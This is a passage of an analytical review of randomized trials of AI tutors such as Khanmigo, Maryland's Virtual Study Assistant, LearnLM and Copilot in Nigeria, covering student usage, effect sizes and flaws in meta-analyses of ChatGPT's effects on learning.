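The gains with Khanmigo look similar to those from Khan Academy without AI. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that each hour of practice raised scores by 0.0072 SD, so ten hours would add about 0.07 SD. They compare this with an earlier study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo, which found gains of 0.0047 SD per hour on average and 0.0086 in the classrooms that used practice time most efficiently. The tutor may still have contributed modestly, because the trial's estimate is compatible with anything from about zero to 0.015 SD per hour.

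Among students who had Khanmigo, those who mastered one more skill per week scored 0.015 SD higher at the end of the term. Those who had one more chat per week scored 0.006 SD higher, but this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for skills mastered.

That second result is weaker evidence against the tutor than it seems, because the analysis holds mastered skills constant. If Khanmigo helped students, it presumably did so by helping them master skills, and the adjustment would hide that benefit. But the link was already tiny before the adjustment, and students who chat more may differ from their classmates in other ways.

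The best reason to think the AI contributed little is that students seldom used it. In the second year, Oreopoulos and Low could match messages to exercises for 563 students, 96% of whom messaged Khanmigo at least once. But the median student sent no messages on two-thirds of the days they practised, and messaged Khanmigo in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. When students did write to it after a mistake, they typically sent three messages.

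| What students sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A short answer to Khanmigo's question, without explanation | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested request | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| A minimal reply such as "idk", or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated to the task | 9.3% |

One student asked what "perpendicular" meant, a question a prepared hint might not have covered. Another asked for an essay on the history of pizza, and Khanmigo recommended Khan Academy's writing tool.

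The largest category is hard to interpret because a student who types "60" after Khanmigo asks for an angle may be making minimal effort or may be doing what the tutor asked. The 14.5% is therefore a low estimate of the share of messages that involved some thought. It is a better measure of how often students put a question or an argument into words, which a language model can respond to and older software mostly can't.

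### Sal Khan's reading and the redesign

Khan Academy had no part in designing or running the trial. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, the organization's founder, argues that 0.14 SD is the figure that matters and that the averages of 0.06 and 0.08 understate the benefit. He stresses that most comparison students also had educational software, so the gain comes on top of whatever that software achieved. This is a fair point, and it makes even a small gain more impressive.

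Khan's account of the 0.14 is mistaken, though. He writes that the researchers isolated the students who stayed in the sessions for the whole second year, but they scaled up the average for everyone. When they limited the analysis to students still in the sessions, the effect per term was 0.039, almost the same as the 0.040 for the full sample. That comparison is biased against the programme, because the assigned students who remained had lower starting scores than the comparison students who remained. Still, the researchers did not directly observe a gain of 0.14 in any group, and the figure covers the exercises and the tutor together.

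Khan accepts that students rarely used Khanmigo. According to Chalkbeat, an education news site, he had earlier called it a "non-event" for most students. He later told the site that the trial showed "how much motivation matters". He blames much of the low use on the design, which required students to open the tutor themselves. Khan Academy has since rebuilt its classroom product so that Khanmigo is active throughout practice, and all its partner school districts are due to use the new version in the 2026–27 school year.

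One result from the trial is discouraging for this plan. On January 29, 2026, Khan Academy changed Khanmigo to open automatically shortly after the page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it, whether or not they had made a mistake.

Redesigning the tutor to respond when a student goes wrong may still work, because that is a much bigger change than an open chat window. In a companion trial in the same district, a chatbot appeared without being asked and students had to answer correctly before moving on. The results were modestly encouraging.

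### The University of Maryland's assistant

Use of the AI tutor was optional at the University of Maryland, whereas the Tennessee students had fixed practice time and a teacher in the room. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports on a trial there with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in autumn 2025. The university had built the tutor, called the Virtual Study Assistant, and its provost wanted evidence before offering it across the campus.

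The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and drew on materials each instructor selected, such as slides and readings. Instructors could leave it in its normal mode, which answered directly, or switch it to a tutoring mode that guided students towards an answer. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose which ones would get the assistant. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that fifteen instructors received it.

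| Outcome, in sections of the same course | Effect of access to the assistant |
|---|---|
| Final grade | −0.37 SD |
| Views of course pages | −0.37 SD |
| Days active on the course site | −0.51 SD |
| Recorded participation (discussion posts, assignments, quizzes) | −0.90 SD |

Across all the courses, including those matched only with similar ones, grades fell by 0.29 SD, but the evidence was weaker (p < 0.10). The estimated losses were more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to college as for other students. Homework scores did not rise and may have fallen.

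Liu, Sweet and colleagues classified 73.8% of students' requests to the assistant as seeking information, explanations or solutions, and 11.3% as practice or test preparation. Only 0.7% asked for feedback on the student's own work. The first category is broad, since it includes both asking why a proof works and asking for the finished proof. The 0.7% is more informative, because intelligent tutoring systems mainly check students' own attempts.

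### Whether the assistant lowered the grades

A fall of 0.37 SD is large enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. But Bartanen (2026), an education professor, points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant. About 40% of those users had only one session, and most of the activity came from one or two science and technology courses. Bartanen argues that a tool that so few students used should have had almost no effect on the average grade.

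Arithmetic supports this objection. If the assistant affected only the students who used it, and the same 15% used it in every kind of course, their grades would have to have fallen by 0.37 ÷ 0.15, or about 2.5 SD. That loss would be larger than the gain Bloom reported for tutoring, yet many of these students had opened the assistant only once. The smaller estimate of 0.29 would still require a loss of nearly 2 SD.

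The assistant's presence on the course site might instead have lowered grades by making AI use seem acceptable, so that students turned to ChatGPT for their assignments. *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class*, a 2026 opinion piece by the blogger L O L G O P, favours this explanation and reports that grades also dipped among students who never used the assistant. But students who outsource their work usually get better homework marks, as they did in the Chinese county, and the Maryland students' homework marks did not improve.

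Another possible explanation is that the two groups of instructors differed. Instructors set their own exams, grade their own students, and decide how many quizzes and discussions to put on the course site. If those who got the assistant graded more strictly or used the site less, their students would have had lower grades and less recorded participation even if nobody had opened the assistant. This would also explain why grades dipped among students who didn't use it.

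The usual remedy is random assignment, which makes differences between instructors equally likely to favour either side. With thousands of instructors these differences would nearly cancel out, but with 15 on each side they may not. If instructors' average grades had an SD of 0.4 on the students' grade scale, two random groups of 15 would typically differ by about 0.15, and by 0.29 or more about one time in twenty. Matching instructors by course reduces this problem, but sections of the same course involve fewer instructors.

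Grades, page views, active days and participation all fell, and users of the assistant were more likely than non-users in the same classes to say they asked their instructors fewer questions. These results are consistent with the assistant replacing other ways of learning. But the measures are not independent, because a single instructor who makes little use of the course site would lower several of them at once. The survey also covers too few users to explain a fall across whole classes.

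Final grades usually combine exams with work students do at home, so even a reliable fall in grades would not measure unassisted performance alone.

The trial is therefore strong evidence that students ignored this assistant, but weak evidence that it harmed them. It also provides little evidence about tutors with guardrails, because only two instructors had the tutoring mode switched on at the end of the term. The university seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. Its provost, Jennifer King Rice, who co-wrote the study, said "We don't have clear findings from the study" (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*). The campus-wide launch remains on hold.

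### Optional tutors before exams

Usage records from other university courses also show that students used optional tutors in bursts. Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026), in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, analysed 500 conversations from four courses. Three, in biochemistry, medical sciences and data science, offered optional tools designed to guide students. The fourth, in computer science, encouraged students to use an unrestricted assistant for all their coursework.

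For each optional tool, 41% to 60% of the semester's use fell in a single week. Students used the unrestricted assistant much more evenly across the semester because they had assignments every week.

A language model rated how much students sought answers and how much they explored ideas in each conversation. It classified 66.5% of conversations with the guided tools as answer-seeking and 15.5% as mainly exploratory, compared with 92% and 2% of conversations with the unrestricted assistant. Guidance may have contributed to the difference, but the courses also differed in subject, assignments and what the tools were for. One guided tool drilled students on past exam questions, so there was little to explore.

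Two tutors in the biochemistry course allow a closer comparison, because the same students used one after the other. The first asked guiding questions but gave the answer when a student pressed for it. The second was supposed to ask only guiding questions until the student showed understanding. Kobler and colleagues measured how often students resisted:

resistance = (demands for the answer + ½ × hints ignored) ÷ all hints and guiding questions

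A student's resistance score is the number of hints after which they demand the answer, plus half the number they ignore, divided by the total number of hints. A student who gets ten hints, demands the answer after two and ignores two more scores 0.3. The average score was 0.16 with the flexible tutor and 0.33 with the strict one. Conversations averaged 9.0 messages with the flexible tutor and 14.5 with the strict one.

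The doubling suggests that students push back when a tutor won't give in, but the strict tutor came later in the semester, when students were more tired and closer to their exams. The conversations may have been longer because students thought harder or because they needed more messages to get what they wanted. Kobler and colleagues had no test scores, so they could not tell which tutor taught more.

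When the researchers read a sample of conversations themselves, they rated 81% as showing no dependence on assignments and concluded that students rarely copied assignment text. The paper's summary therefore needs more caution where it says that students frequently pasted in assignment questions when a chatbot was part of the course. The language model used to classify the conversations had greatly overestimated how many were related to assignments. For the medical sciences tool, it flagged 72%, while the human raters found 7%.

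### From help abuse to help avoidance

Students who don't want to think have a good reason to ask a Cognitive Tutor for help, because its last ("bottom-out") hint gives the answer. With Khanmigo, they have to type a message and answer the question it sends back, and after several exchanges they may still not know what to enter. For students who only want to finish, asking Khanmigo is slower than guessing, skipping the exercise or trying another one.

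Withholding answers can turn help abuse into help avoidance, because students who used to click through the hints may stop asking. One student in Oreopoulos and Low's trial wanted Khanmigo to give the answer because the exercise had already gone wrong and the student saw no point in redoing it. When a tutor refuses, the student doesn't necessarily do any more mathematics. A student who clicks through to a bottom-out hint at least sees a correct step, and some learn from it.

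The switch from abuse to avoidance is an improvement if the student then works the problem out alone, but a loss if the student keeps repeating a mistake that a short explanation would have cleared up. The Tennessee records show how often students wrote to Khanmigo after a mistake, but a student who didn't write could have done either.

A tutor's refusal to give answers is only one reason students avoid it. Students were reluctant to ask older tutoring systems for help, even though those systems would eventually give the answer. The Maryland assistant gave direct answers in nearly every course, yet 85% of students never used it. They had other chatbots and perhaps little reason to learn a new one.

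Withholding answers does not always drive students away. In the Turkish experiment, students wrote more to GPT Tutor, which withheld answers, than others did to the unrestricted chatbot. But their practice was graded and an exam came straight afterwards, which gave them a reason to persist. Whether students avoid a tutor probably depends as much on what they gain by getting the problem right as on how much of the answer the tutor gives. A proper test would need to give comparable students a version of Khanmigo that provides answers, and no trial has done this.

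### Low use and ineffective help

A tutor can fail to raise scores because students don't use it or because its help doesn't teach them anything. If the tutor has no effect on students who ignore it, then:

average effect of offering the tutor = share of students who use it × average effect on those students

Suppose a tutor raises its users' scores by 0.30 SD, as much as a good human tutoring programme, but only 15% of students use it. The average gain across all students is 0.045 SD, which a trial the size of the one in Tennessee could easily miss. A tutor that everyone used but that raised scores by only 0.045 SD would produce the same average, and nobody could tell the two apart without usage records.

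*Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomized trials of an AI reading tutor in elementary schools. The main problem was low use. Some students used the tutor alone, while others had a human tutor beside them to keep them engaged, not to teach them to read.

Schools set aside two 30-minute sessions a week for the tutor (Jacobson, 2026, *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*). K-12 Dive reports that only about 61% of students in one district and 53% in the other used it, and that average use was 2.18 minutes a week in the first district and 5.23 in the second. The human helpers raised average use by 1 minute a week in the first district and 4.4 in the second, but reading scores did not improve.

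This was to be expected with so little use. Over 30 weeks, an extra 4.4 minutes a week comes to 2.2 hours. If an hour of reading practice raised scores as much as an hour of mathematics practice did in Tennessee, those 2.2 hours would raise them by less than 0.02 SD. Carly Robinson, the lead author, told Chalkbeat (*Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, 2026) that the results don't necessarily mean AI tutoring doesn't work, because students used it far less than they would need to.

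That is the correct reading of the test scores, but low use is also a result. If a school's students won't use a tutor even in time set aside for it, its effect on an ideal student is of limited interest to the school. The Overdeck Family Foundation lists several possible reasons for the low use, including that students preferred to ask a teacher or that they did not find the tool compelling, which would be a fault in the product.

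Khanmigo seems more to blame for its thin dialogue with students than Oreopoulos and Low suggest. They regard the thin dialogue as "less a defect of the AI tutor" than a lack of interest among students. But getting reluctant students to say what they are thinking is a large part of a human tutor's job, and a tutor who stayed silent through five mistakes out of six would be doing it badly. Even a Cognitive Tutor offers a hint after repeated mistakes, without waiting for the student to ask.

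Developers often respond to evidence of low use by pointing to the students who use a product as recommended. Jacobson describes a Utah evaluation of Amira, an AI reading tutor, which found that struggling readers who used it did better than similar children who did not. Only 249 of 8,036 struggling readers in the first three grades, about 3%, had reached the recommended time. Education researchers call this the "five-percent problem". It undermines the case for the product, and it also undermines the comparison, because children who do all their recommended practice tend to be unusually motivated or well supervised.

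Some tools do better. Barshay describes Goblins, a mathematics site with an AI tutor that can talk with students and draw on a shared whiteboard. A school district in Arizona introduced it to 6,000 middle-school students in 2025–26. Teachers chose which problems to assign and to which students. About half the students solved at least two problems a week, and this half scored 0.11 SD higher on a standardized test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all.

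The study had no random assignment, so more motivated students may account for the 0.11. The level of use is more informative, and it suggests that students are more likely to work with an AI tutor when a teacher assigns the work. However, two problems a week is a low threshold for use, and only 6% of the students used Goblins for at least half an hour a week.

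## Generative tutors placed inside structured lessons

Students could ignore Khanmigo or the Maryland assistant because nothing in the lesson depended on using it. In other trials, researchers built a generative tutor into the lesson, along with some feature of an ITS or human tutoring. Most of these trials found at least small gains on tests taken without AI. Few can show how much of the gain came from the AI, because the comparison group often lacked the other features too.

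### Help after a mistake, and a mastery rule

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial that best isolates the effect of the AI. It tested an AI tutor inside NUMI, a computer-assisted learning program for middle-school mathematics with short videos, practice problems, immediate marking and worked solutions. In March 2026, 6,997 students in Hamilton County, the Tennessee district that also tried Khanmigo, used NUMI for one class period of about 50 minutes. Teachers could help with technical problems but not with the mathematics.

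The software randomly assigned each student to have an AI tutor or not, and to follow a mastery rule or not. It also randomly chose which of two topics the student practised.

After a mistake, students without AI saw a worked solution. For students with AI, the tutor opened automatically, suggested what had probably gone wrong and went through the solution with a question at each step. Students could also ask the tutor for help before starting a problem, and it then offered two possible first steps, one correct and one based on a common error.

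Under the mastery rule, students had to get three problems in a row right before moving on. The others could move on after trying one.

A week later, 6,327 of the students took a four-question test, with two questions on the topic they had practised and two on the other topic. The table gives a figure for each group, calculated by combining the trial's estimates.

| | Neither | Mastery rule only | AI only | Both |
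|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems completed in the first exercise | 5.2 | 9.8 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| Minutes spent on it | 9.0 | 15.7 | 10.6 | 16.9 |
| Students who got three in a row right | 30% | 58% | 28% | 57% |
| Correct a week later, practised topic | 39% | 37% | 37% | 39% |
| Correct a week later, other topic | 34% | 32% | 32% | 33% |

The AI helped students recover from mistakes, but recovery took longer. Among students under the mastery rule, the next attempt after a mistake was correct 40% of the time with AI and 32% without it. Students with AI needed about one fewer attempt to reach a correct answer, but took about eight minutes instead of five. The AI also prevented some mistakes, so the two groups were recovering from somewhat different sets of mistakes.

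The mastery rule nearly doubled the share of students who got three problems in a row right, but students under the rule did no better on the test. One reason may be that three correct answers in a row are weak evidence of mastery. A student who gets each problem right 40% of the time, and never improves, has about a 31% chance of getting three in a row right in ten problems. The rule also took up time, and only 56% of the students under it reached the second exercise, compared with 78% of the others.

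The most encouraging result comes from one test question, which matched the first exercise. Among students under the mastery rule, 40.2% of those with AI got it right, compared with 37.0% of those without (p = 0.065). The two groups did equally well on the matching question from the topic they had not practised, so the AI group was probably not just better at mathematics.

Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that AI works best when students have a reason to persist after a mistake. That may be true, but in the table, students with both the rule and the AI scored about the same as students with neither, so a school has little reason to adopt the combination. The rule and the AI each seemed to lower scores slightly when used alone. All these differences are small, and one lesson may be too short to show a benefit.

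Both groups had the videos, problems, solutions and class time, so the design isolates the effect of the AI. It also largely avoids the low use seen with Khanmigo. Students with AI under the mastery rule averaged 2.3 guided solutions and two requests for help getting started, and 42% typed at least one real message about the mathematics. The small gain is therefore less likely to be due to students ignoring the tutor.

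### Choosing the next problem

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether students benefit when software chooses each student's next problem, as an ITS does. The study took place in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. All the students had the same lessons and the same guard-railed tutor. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to a fixed series of problems that went from easy to hard. For the other half, the software chose the difficulty of each problem.

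Ordinary knowledge tracing would have worked badly here. A beginner's first attempt at a program nearly always fails, often because of a typing error, so an estimate based on right and wrong first attempts would hardly ever rise. Chung and colleagues instead described each student's progress in a unit with three numbers: the starting level, the highest level the student could reach and the speed of learning. The software chose problems in three steps:

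1. It kept a list of possible combinations of the three numbers, each with a probability.
2. After each problem, a language model estimated how many serious attempts the student had made, ignoring edits that only changed the layout, and rated how productively the student had used the tutor. The software then raised the probability of the combinations that fitted this behaviour best.
3. It simulated many sequences of problems at four levels of difficulty, picked the sequence with the best predicted result and gave the student its first problem.

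The final exam was on paper, without digital devices. Students whose problems the software had chosen scored 0.15 SD higher than those given a fixed series (plausible range 0.02 to 0.28). Beginners gained 0.215 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. A fixed series probably suits the average student, which may explain why beginners gained more from a flexible one.

These results cover 770 of the 1,047 students who took part. The researchers excluded the rest for reasons such as dropping out or suspected cheating, and found no significant difference in dropout between the groups.

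Chung and colleagues say that, by some estimates, 0.15 SD is equivalent to six to nine months of schooling. This is hard to take literally, since the course lasted only five months. The conversion assumes that students gain 0.20 to 0.30 SD in a school year, a rate that comes from research on schooling in general and may not apply to a first programming course.

Every student had the chatbot, so the trial measures the effect of the choice of problems but not of the chatbot. It also did not hold study time constant. Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but the group with chosen problems spent longer on them, and in the researchers' analysis this extra time accounts for nearly all of the gain. The better-matched problems may have kept students working, or they may have taken longer because they were harder on average.

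The study also had no group that used an older method of choosing problems, so a simpler method that ignored the chats might have worked as well.

### Prepared solutions and a set lesson

Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller of Harvard University gave their physics tutor the correct solutions in advance to prevent errors, as the designers of GPT Tutor had done. Their trial in autumn 2023 had 194 students, according to Harvard's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024). Each group had one lesson in class and another with the AI tutor at home, in consecutive weeks.

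KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* describes a tutor that was supposed to reveal one step at a time and encourage students to try it first. The tutor had the same activities as the class, along with the feedback notes Kestin planned to use there. Students used it at home at set times, with a supervisor on Zoom. The comparison was demanding because students in the class worked on problems together before the instructor explained them.

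Students took a short test immediately before and after each lesson. The median score was 2.75 points beforehand, 3.5 after the class and 4.5 after the AI lesson. Kestin and Miller's team subtracted 2.75 from both later scores to get gains of 0.75 and 1.75 points. They reported that students had learned more than twice as much with the AI as in the class.

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2026), an independent re-analysis of their data, disputes the claim that gains doubled. When it compares each student's later score with their earlier one, the median gain is 1.21 points for the class and 1.58 for the AI lesson, only 31% more. When it adjusts statistically for the earlier score, the AI lesson adds about 0.7 points to the final score.

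The re-analysis reports those 0.7 points as an improvement of about 20%, but that is a percentage of the final score, which includes what students knew before the lesson. By the same calculation, a student who started at 2.75 would gain about 0.85 points in class and 1.53 with the AI, or 1.8 times as much. The ratio therefore depends too heavily on the method to be informative, and the difference of 0.7 points is more reliable.

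Some results are also missing. The data include 174 class lessons but only 142 AI lessons. If less motivated students were more likely to miss the session at home, the AI lesson would look better than it was. Among the 63% of students with results from both lessons, the AI lesson's advantage was 0.6 points.

The trial doesn't isolate the effect of the AI, because students at home also worked alone, at their own pace and with carefully prepared explanations. VanLehn's physics experiments suggest that such explanations can work about as well without a conversation. A third group with the Harvard solutions but no chatbot would have shown whether the conversation mattered. The tests also came straight after the lessons, so they give little evidence of what students remembered by the final exam.

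In another trial, *StudentBench* (2026), students took a test with questions from the GRE, an admissions test for American graduate schools, and then had a one-hour session with an AI or human tutor. Both kinds of tutor used the student's mistakes to plan the session. Students taught by AI and human tutors made equivalent gains on a second test with different questions.

"Equivalent" here means that the study ruled out a difference of more than 0.25 standard deviations of students' gains in either direction. The true difference could still be large enough for many schools to care about. The human tutors had the same time and list of mistakes, so the trial compares AI with human teaching fairly well, but only over a single hour.

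### A human tutor who checks the AI

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five schools, run on the British mathematics platform Eedi. The tutor was LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini model with extra training for teaching. Human tutors checked each of its messages before a pupil saw it.

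When a pupil got the first question in a unit wrong, help appeared automatically. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to get a prepared hint about their mistake and 74 to get a live chat. They also randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor alone or to LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. LearnLM had the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception. The explanation was similar to the descriptions of common mistakes in some older tutoring systems.

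| Pupils who answered correctly | Prepared hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, with a tutor checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any question in the unit after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the most useful because pupils had to answer a new question before getting any more help. LearnLM led the human tutors there by 5.5 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead. Supervised LearnLM probably did at least as well as the human tutors, but the evidence that it did better is weak. The next unit followed directly in the same sequence, so this result doesn't measure what pupils remembered weeks later.

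The supervisors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 messages unchanged or with one or two characters altered. They found five factual errors. Their most common reason for editing a message was pace (44% of edits), often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had understood or lost patience. An unsupervised tutor would have sent those messages unedited, and students' resistance to the strict biochemistry tutor suggests that some pupils would then have stopped answering.

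The trial had no group with unsupervised LearnLM, so it can't separate the effect of the AI from that of the human supervision. It shows that AI drafts did not make an expert tutor's teaching worse, and may have improved it. Three of the five tutors the researchers interviewed said they had learned something about teaching from LearnLM's messages. If they applied this in their own chats, the difference between the two kinds of tutoring would have shrunk.

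*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested a tool that suggested replies to less experienced tutors during live chats. The tutor could choose a reply and edit it. Students whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was larger for students of lower-rated tutors. Tutors with the tool asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers.

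This trial isolates the effect of adding AI suggestions to human tutoring. But because a person still decided what to send, the trial can't show what would happen if students used the AI without a tutor.

### Copilot in teacher-led sessions in Nigeria

The best evidence that students can learn from a general-purpose chatbot in a structured lesson comes from a World Bank programme in Benin City, Nigeria. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) tested Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on GPT-4, as an English tutor. Copilot had no special training for the programme, and the teachers and lesson plans provided the structure.

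First-year senior secondary students, typically aged 15, could attend two 90-minute sessions a week after school for six weeks. They worked in pairs at a computer, usually with about 30 students in the room. Each session covered a topic from the national curriculum and began with a prepared prompt for Copilot to act as a tutor and help students learn instead of just giving answers. The pairs could then type whatever they liked while the teacher walked around and kept them on task. At the end, the class discussed what they had learned.

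The researchers randomly chose participants from interested students at nine schools. On a final pencil-and-paper test, the participants scored 0.24 SD higher in English than the students who were not chosen. The more widely quoted gain of 0.31 SD is for the whole test, which also covered AI and digital skills. On the schools' own end-of-year English exam, which covered much more than the six weeks of sessions, the gain was 0.21 SD.

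The exam result is especially encouraging because the researchers had no part in setting the exam. These students may have done better than the Turkish students with GPT Base because they had no graded practice problems to get through and because a teacher could see what they typed.

The comparison group, however, received no programme. The participants had up to 18 hours of extra English, a teacher in the room and a partner to work with, and any of these might have raised their scores. De Simone and colleagues credit the programme as a whole. They doubt that extra time with teachers explains all the gain, because human tutoring has little effect in large groups. Their argument is reasonable, but settling it would require another after-school group that studied the same topics without Copilot. They suggest comparing the programme with human tutoring in future.

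Many students also missed the final test, especially in the comparison group. Of the 657 students chosen for the programme, 64% took it, compared with 50% of the 671 not chosen. If weaker participants stayed away, the gain would look too large. The effect remained positive in two checks for this problem. It was less stable across schools. Leaving out the largest school, which had about a third of the students, cut the effect from 0.31 to 0.16.

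Other problems may have hidden part of the benefit. Power and internet failures interrupted sessions, participants attended only 72% of sessions on average, and some students in the comparison group also attended.

De Simone and colleagues also estimate that a full school year of the programme could raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 SD, assuming that every extra day would help as much as the average day did in the first six weeks. That assumption is a weak basis for another two-sigma claim, especially since tutoring software has usually shown smaller effects in longer studies.

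De Simone and colleagues also describe a trial in Ghana of the mathematics tutor Rori. Students who could use a phone to study with Rori for an hour a week scored 0.36 SD higher than those who could not. This difference also reflects the extra hour of mathematics, so it does not measure the effect of the AI alone.

### Tools that instructors built for their own courses

Human tutors and teachers usually know what a course will cover and where its students struggle. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) tried to use this knowledge by letting instructors design AI tools for their own classes. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. The researchers randomly assigned classes to introduce their tools immediately or one term later.

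Nineteen classes had coaching tools that asked guiding questions, and 18 had tutors for practice and exam preparation. Others used simulations or had students question characters played by AI. Most instructors required students to try a problem and explain their reasoning before they got an answer. This did not always work. One instructor rewrote the chatbot's instructions several times, but it "kept giving out details and answering discussion questions".

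The researchers compared how exam scores changed from earlier terms in classes with and without the tools, using only exams that students took without AI. Scores rose by 0.32 SD more in the classes with the tools, or by 0.26 SD more when every class counted equally. Both estimates are statistically significant but imprecise, with plausible values from almost zero to more than half an SD.

This is nearly the opposite of the Maryland result, although both trials randomly assigned instructors and used AI tied to the course. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to who designed the tool. But so few Maryland students used the assistant that the fall in their grades may have had nothing to do with who designed it.

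The trial also can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the work that instructors put into it. An instructor who spends weeks writing practice problems and thinking about where students go wrong might raise exam scores even without a chatbot. The tools may also have suited the exams particularly well, since about half of the students who said what they valued most about them mentioned practice and exam preparation. A comparison group whose instructors put the same effort into ordinary practice materials would show how much the AI added.

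## Whether chatbot and tutoring-system effect sizes can be compared

The more successful trials of generative tutors in structured lessons raised scores by about 0.15 to 0.35 SD. Reviews that pool studies of ChatGPT report much larger effects. *Does ChatGPT enhance student learning?* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found an average of 0.70 SD across 62 experiments. Another review, by Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan (2025), reported 0.87 SD for learning performance.

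Kulik and Fletcher's review found a median effect size of 0.66 for intelligent tutoring systems. *Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026) points out that, at face value, ChatGPT's higher effect size means it teaches better than software built only for teaching. The paper then criticizes both reviews.

### A retracted average

A journal in the Nature Portfolio retracted Wang and Fan's review on April 22, 2026. According to the *Retraction Note*, Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic first raised concerns about discrepancies in the analysis, and Wang and Fan did not answer the journal's correspondence about the retraction. A critique titled *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)* lists numerous mistakes in copying data from the original studies, along with inconsistent reporting.

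Some of the problems are visible in the list of included studies. Lawson and colleagues had to set aside a duplicate, a retracted article, an article with no comparison group and another meta-analysis. In two more studies, ChatGPT only helped prepare the materials, and the students never used it.

Another critique, *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*, corrects Wang and Fan's results for publication bias, which arises when disappointing results go unpublished. After the correction, the effects shrank greatly and the evidence of a benefit disappeared. This doesn't establish that ChatGPT has no benefit, and the reanalysis may still contain some of the errors made in extracting the original data.

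The retracted review still circulates. Strömberg and colleagues refer readers to it in a footnote of their June 2026 paper on the Chinese county.

The retraction does not affect Deng and colleagues' estimate of 0.70, but the two reviews were never independent, because 31 of the 51 articles in Wang and Fan's review were also in Deng's. Other reviews disagree widely: *Evaluating the effects of Generative AI on student learning outcomes* gives an average of 0.60 for cognitive outcomes, while *Transforming Learning or Empty Promise?* gives 1.19, which would move an average student to the 88th percentile. In the review that found 0.60, small studies averaged 1.22 and large ones 0.55. Small trials of tutoring systems also reported larger effects than large trials did, which is a reason to distrust both literatures, but the chatbot reviews have fewer large trials to rely on.

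### Tests taken with ChatGPT open

Lawson and colleagues checked 63 comparisons from Deng and colleagues' review and 46 from Wang and Fan's. Two people read each study separately and then settled their disagreements.

| What the studies did | Deng and colleagues | Wang and Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons checked | 63 | 46 |
| Used only self-reports or outcomes such as motivation | 14 | 10 |
| Let the ChatGPT group use it in the final test | 7 | 8 |
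| Measured learning directly, without ChatGPT | 41 | 28 |
| Did not describe what the comparison group did | 20 | 14 |
| Clearly gave both groups similar teaching methods, practice and time | 6 | 3 |

In one of the assisted tests, students translated a text with ChatGPT while the comparison group translated it by hand. Kulik and Fletcher would have excluded this result, which reflects ChatGPT's ability to translate.

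The Turkish experiment can be used to estimate how much difference this makes, because Bastani and colleagues report the SD of the comparison group's scores for both the practice and the exam. On a 100-point scale, the SD was 28.7 for practice and 27.7 for the exam. Dividing each effect in points by the matching SD gives:

| Chatbot | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 13.7 ÷ 28.7 = 0.48 SD | −5.4 ÷ 27.7 = −0.19 SD |
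| GPT Tutor | 36.1 ÷ 28.7 = 1.26 SD | −0.4 ÷ 27.7 = −0.01 SD |

Students who used GPT Tutor showed no gain on the exam, but a reviewer who recorded their practice scores instead would conclude that the tutor was nearly twice as effective as a typical tutoring system.

But assisted tests probably account for only part of the large averages. If 8 of Wang and Fan's 36 comparisons with a direct measure had an effect of 1.26 because students could use ChatGPT during the test, and the other 28 showed no effect, the average would be 8 × 1.26 ÷ 36, or 0.28. That is about a third of the 0.87 they reported. Self-reports may matter less here, because Wang and Fan averaged students' perceptions of their learning separately and got 0.46.

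Lawson and colleagues reject the defence that both reviews labelled their main outcome "performance", which can include work done with help. This is reasonable, because Deng and colleagues' title refers to learning and Wang and Fan recommended ChatGPT for schools based on their result. Deng and colleagues had already warned that many of the experiments had weak baseline controls, simple measures of learning and no calculation of how many students they needed.

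Effect sizes also depend on the kind of test, as they did for tutoring systems, which averaged 0.73 on local tests and 0.13 on standardized ones. *Evaluating the effects of Generative AI on student learning outcomes* reports averages of 0.98 on tests the researchers wrote and 0.56 on standardized tests. That 0.56 is more than four times the tutoring systems' average on standardized tests and far above the 0.20 that counts as large for an education programme.

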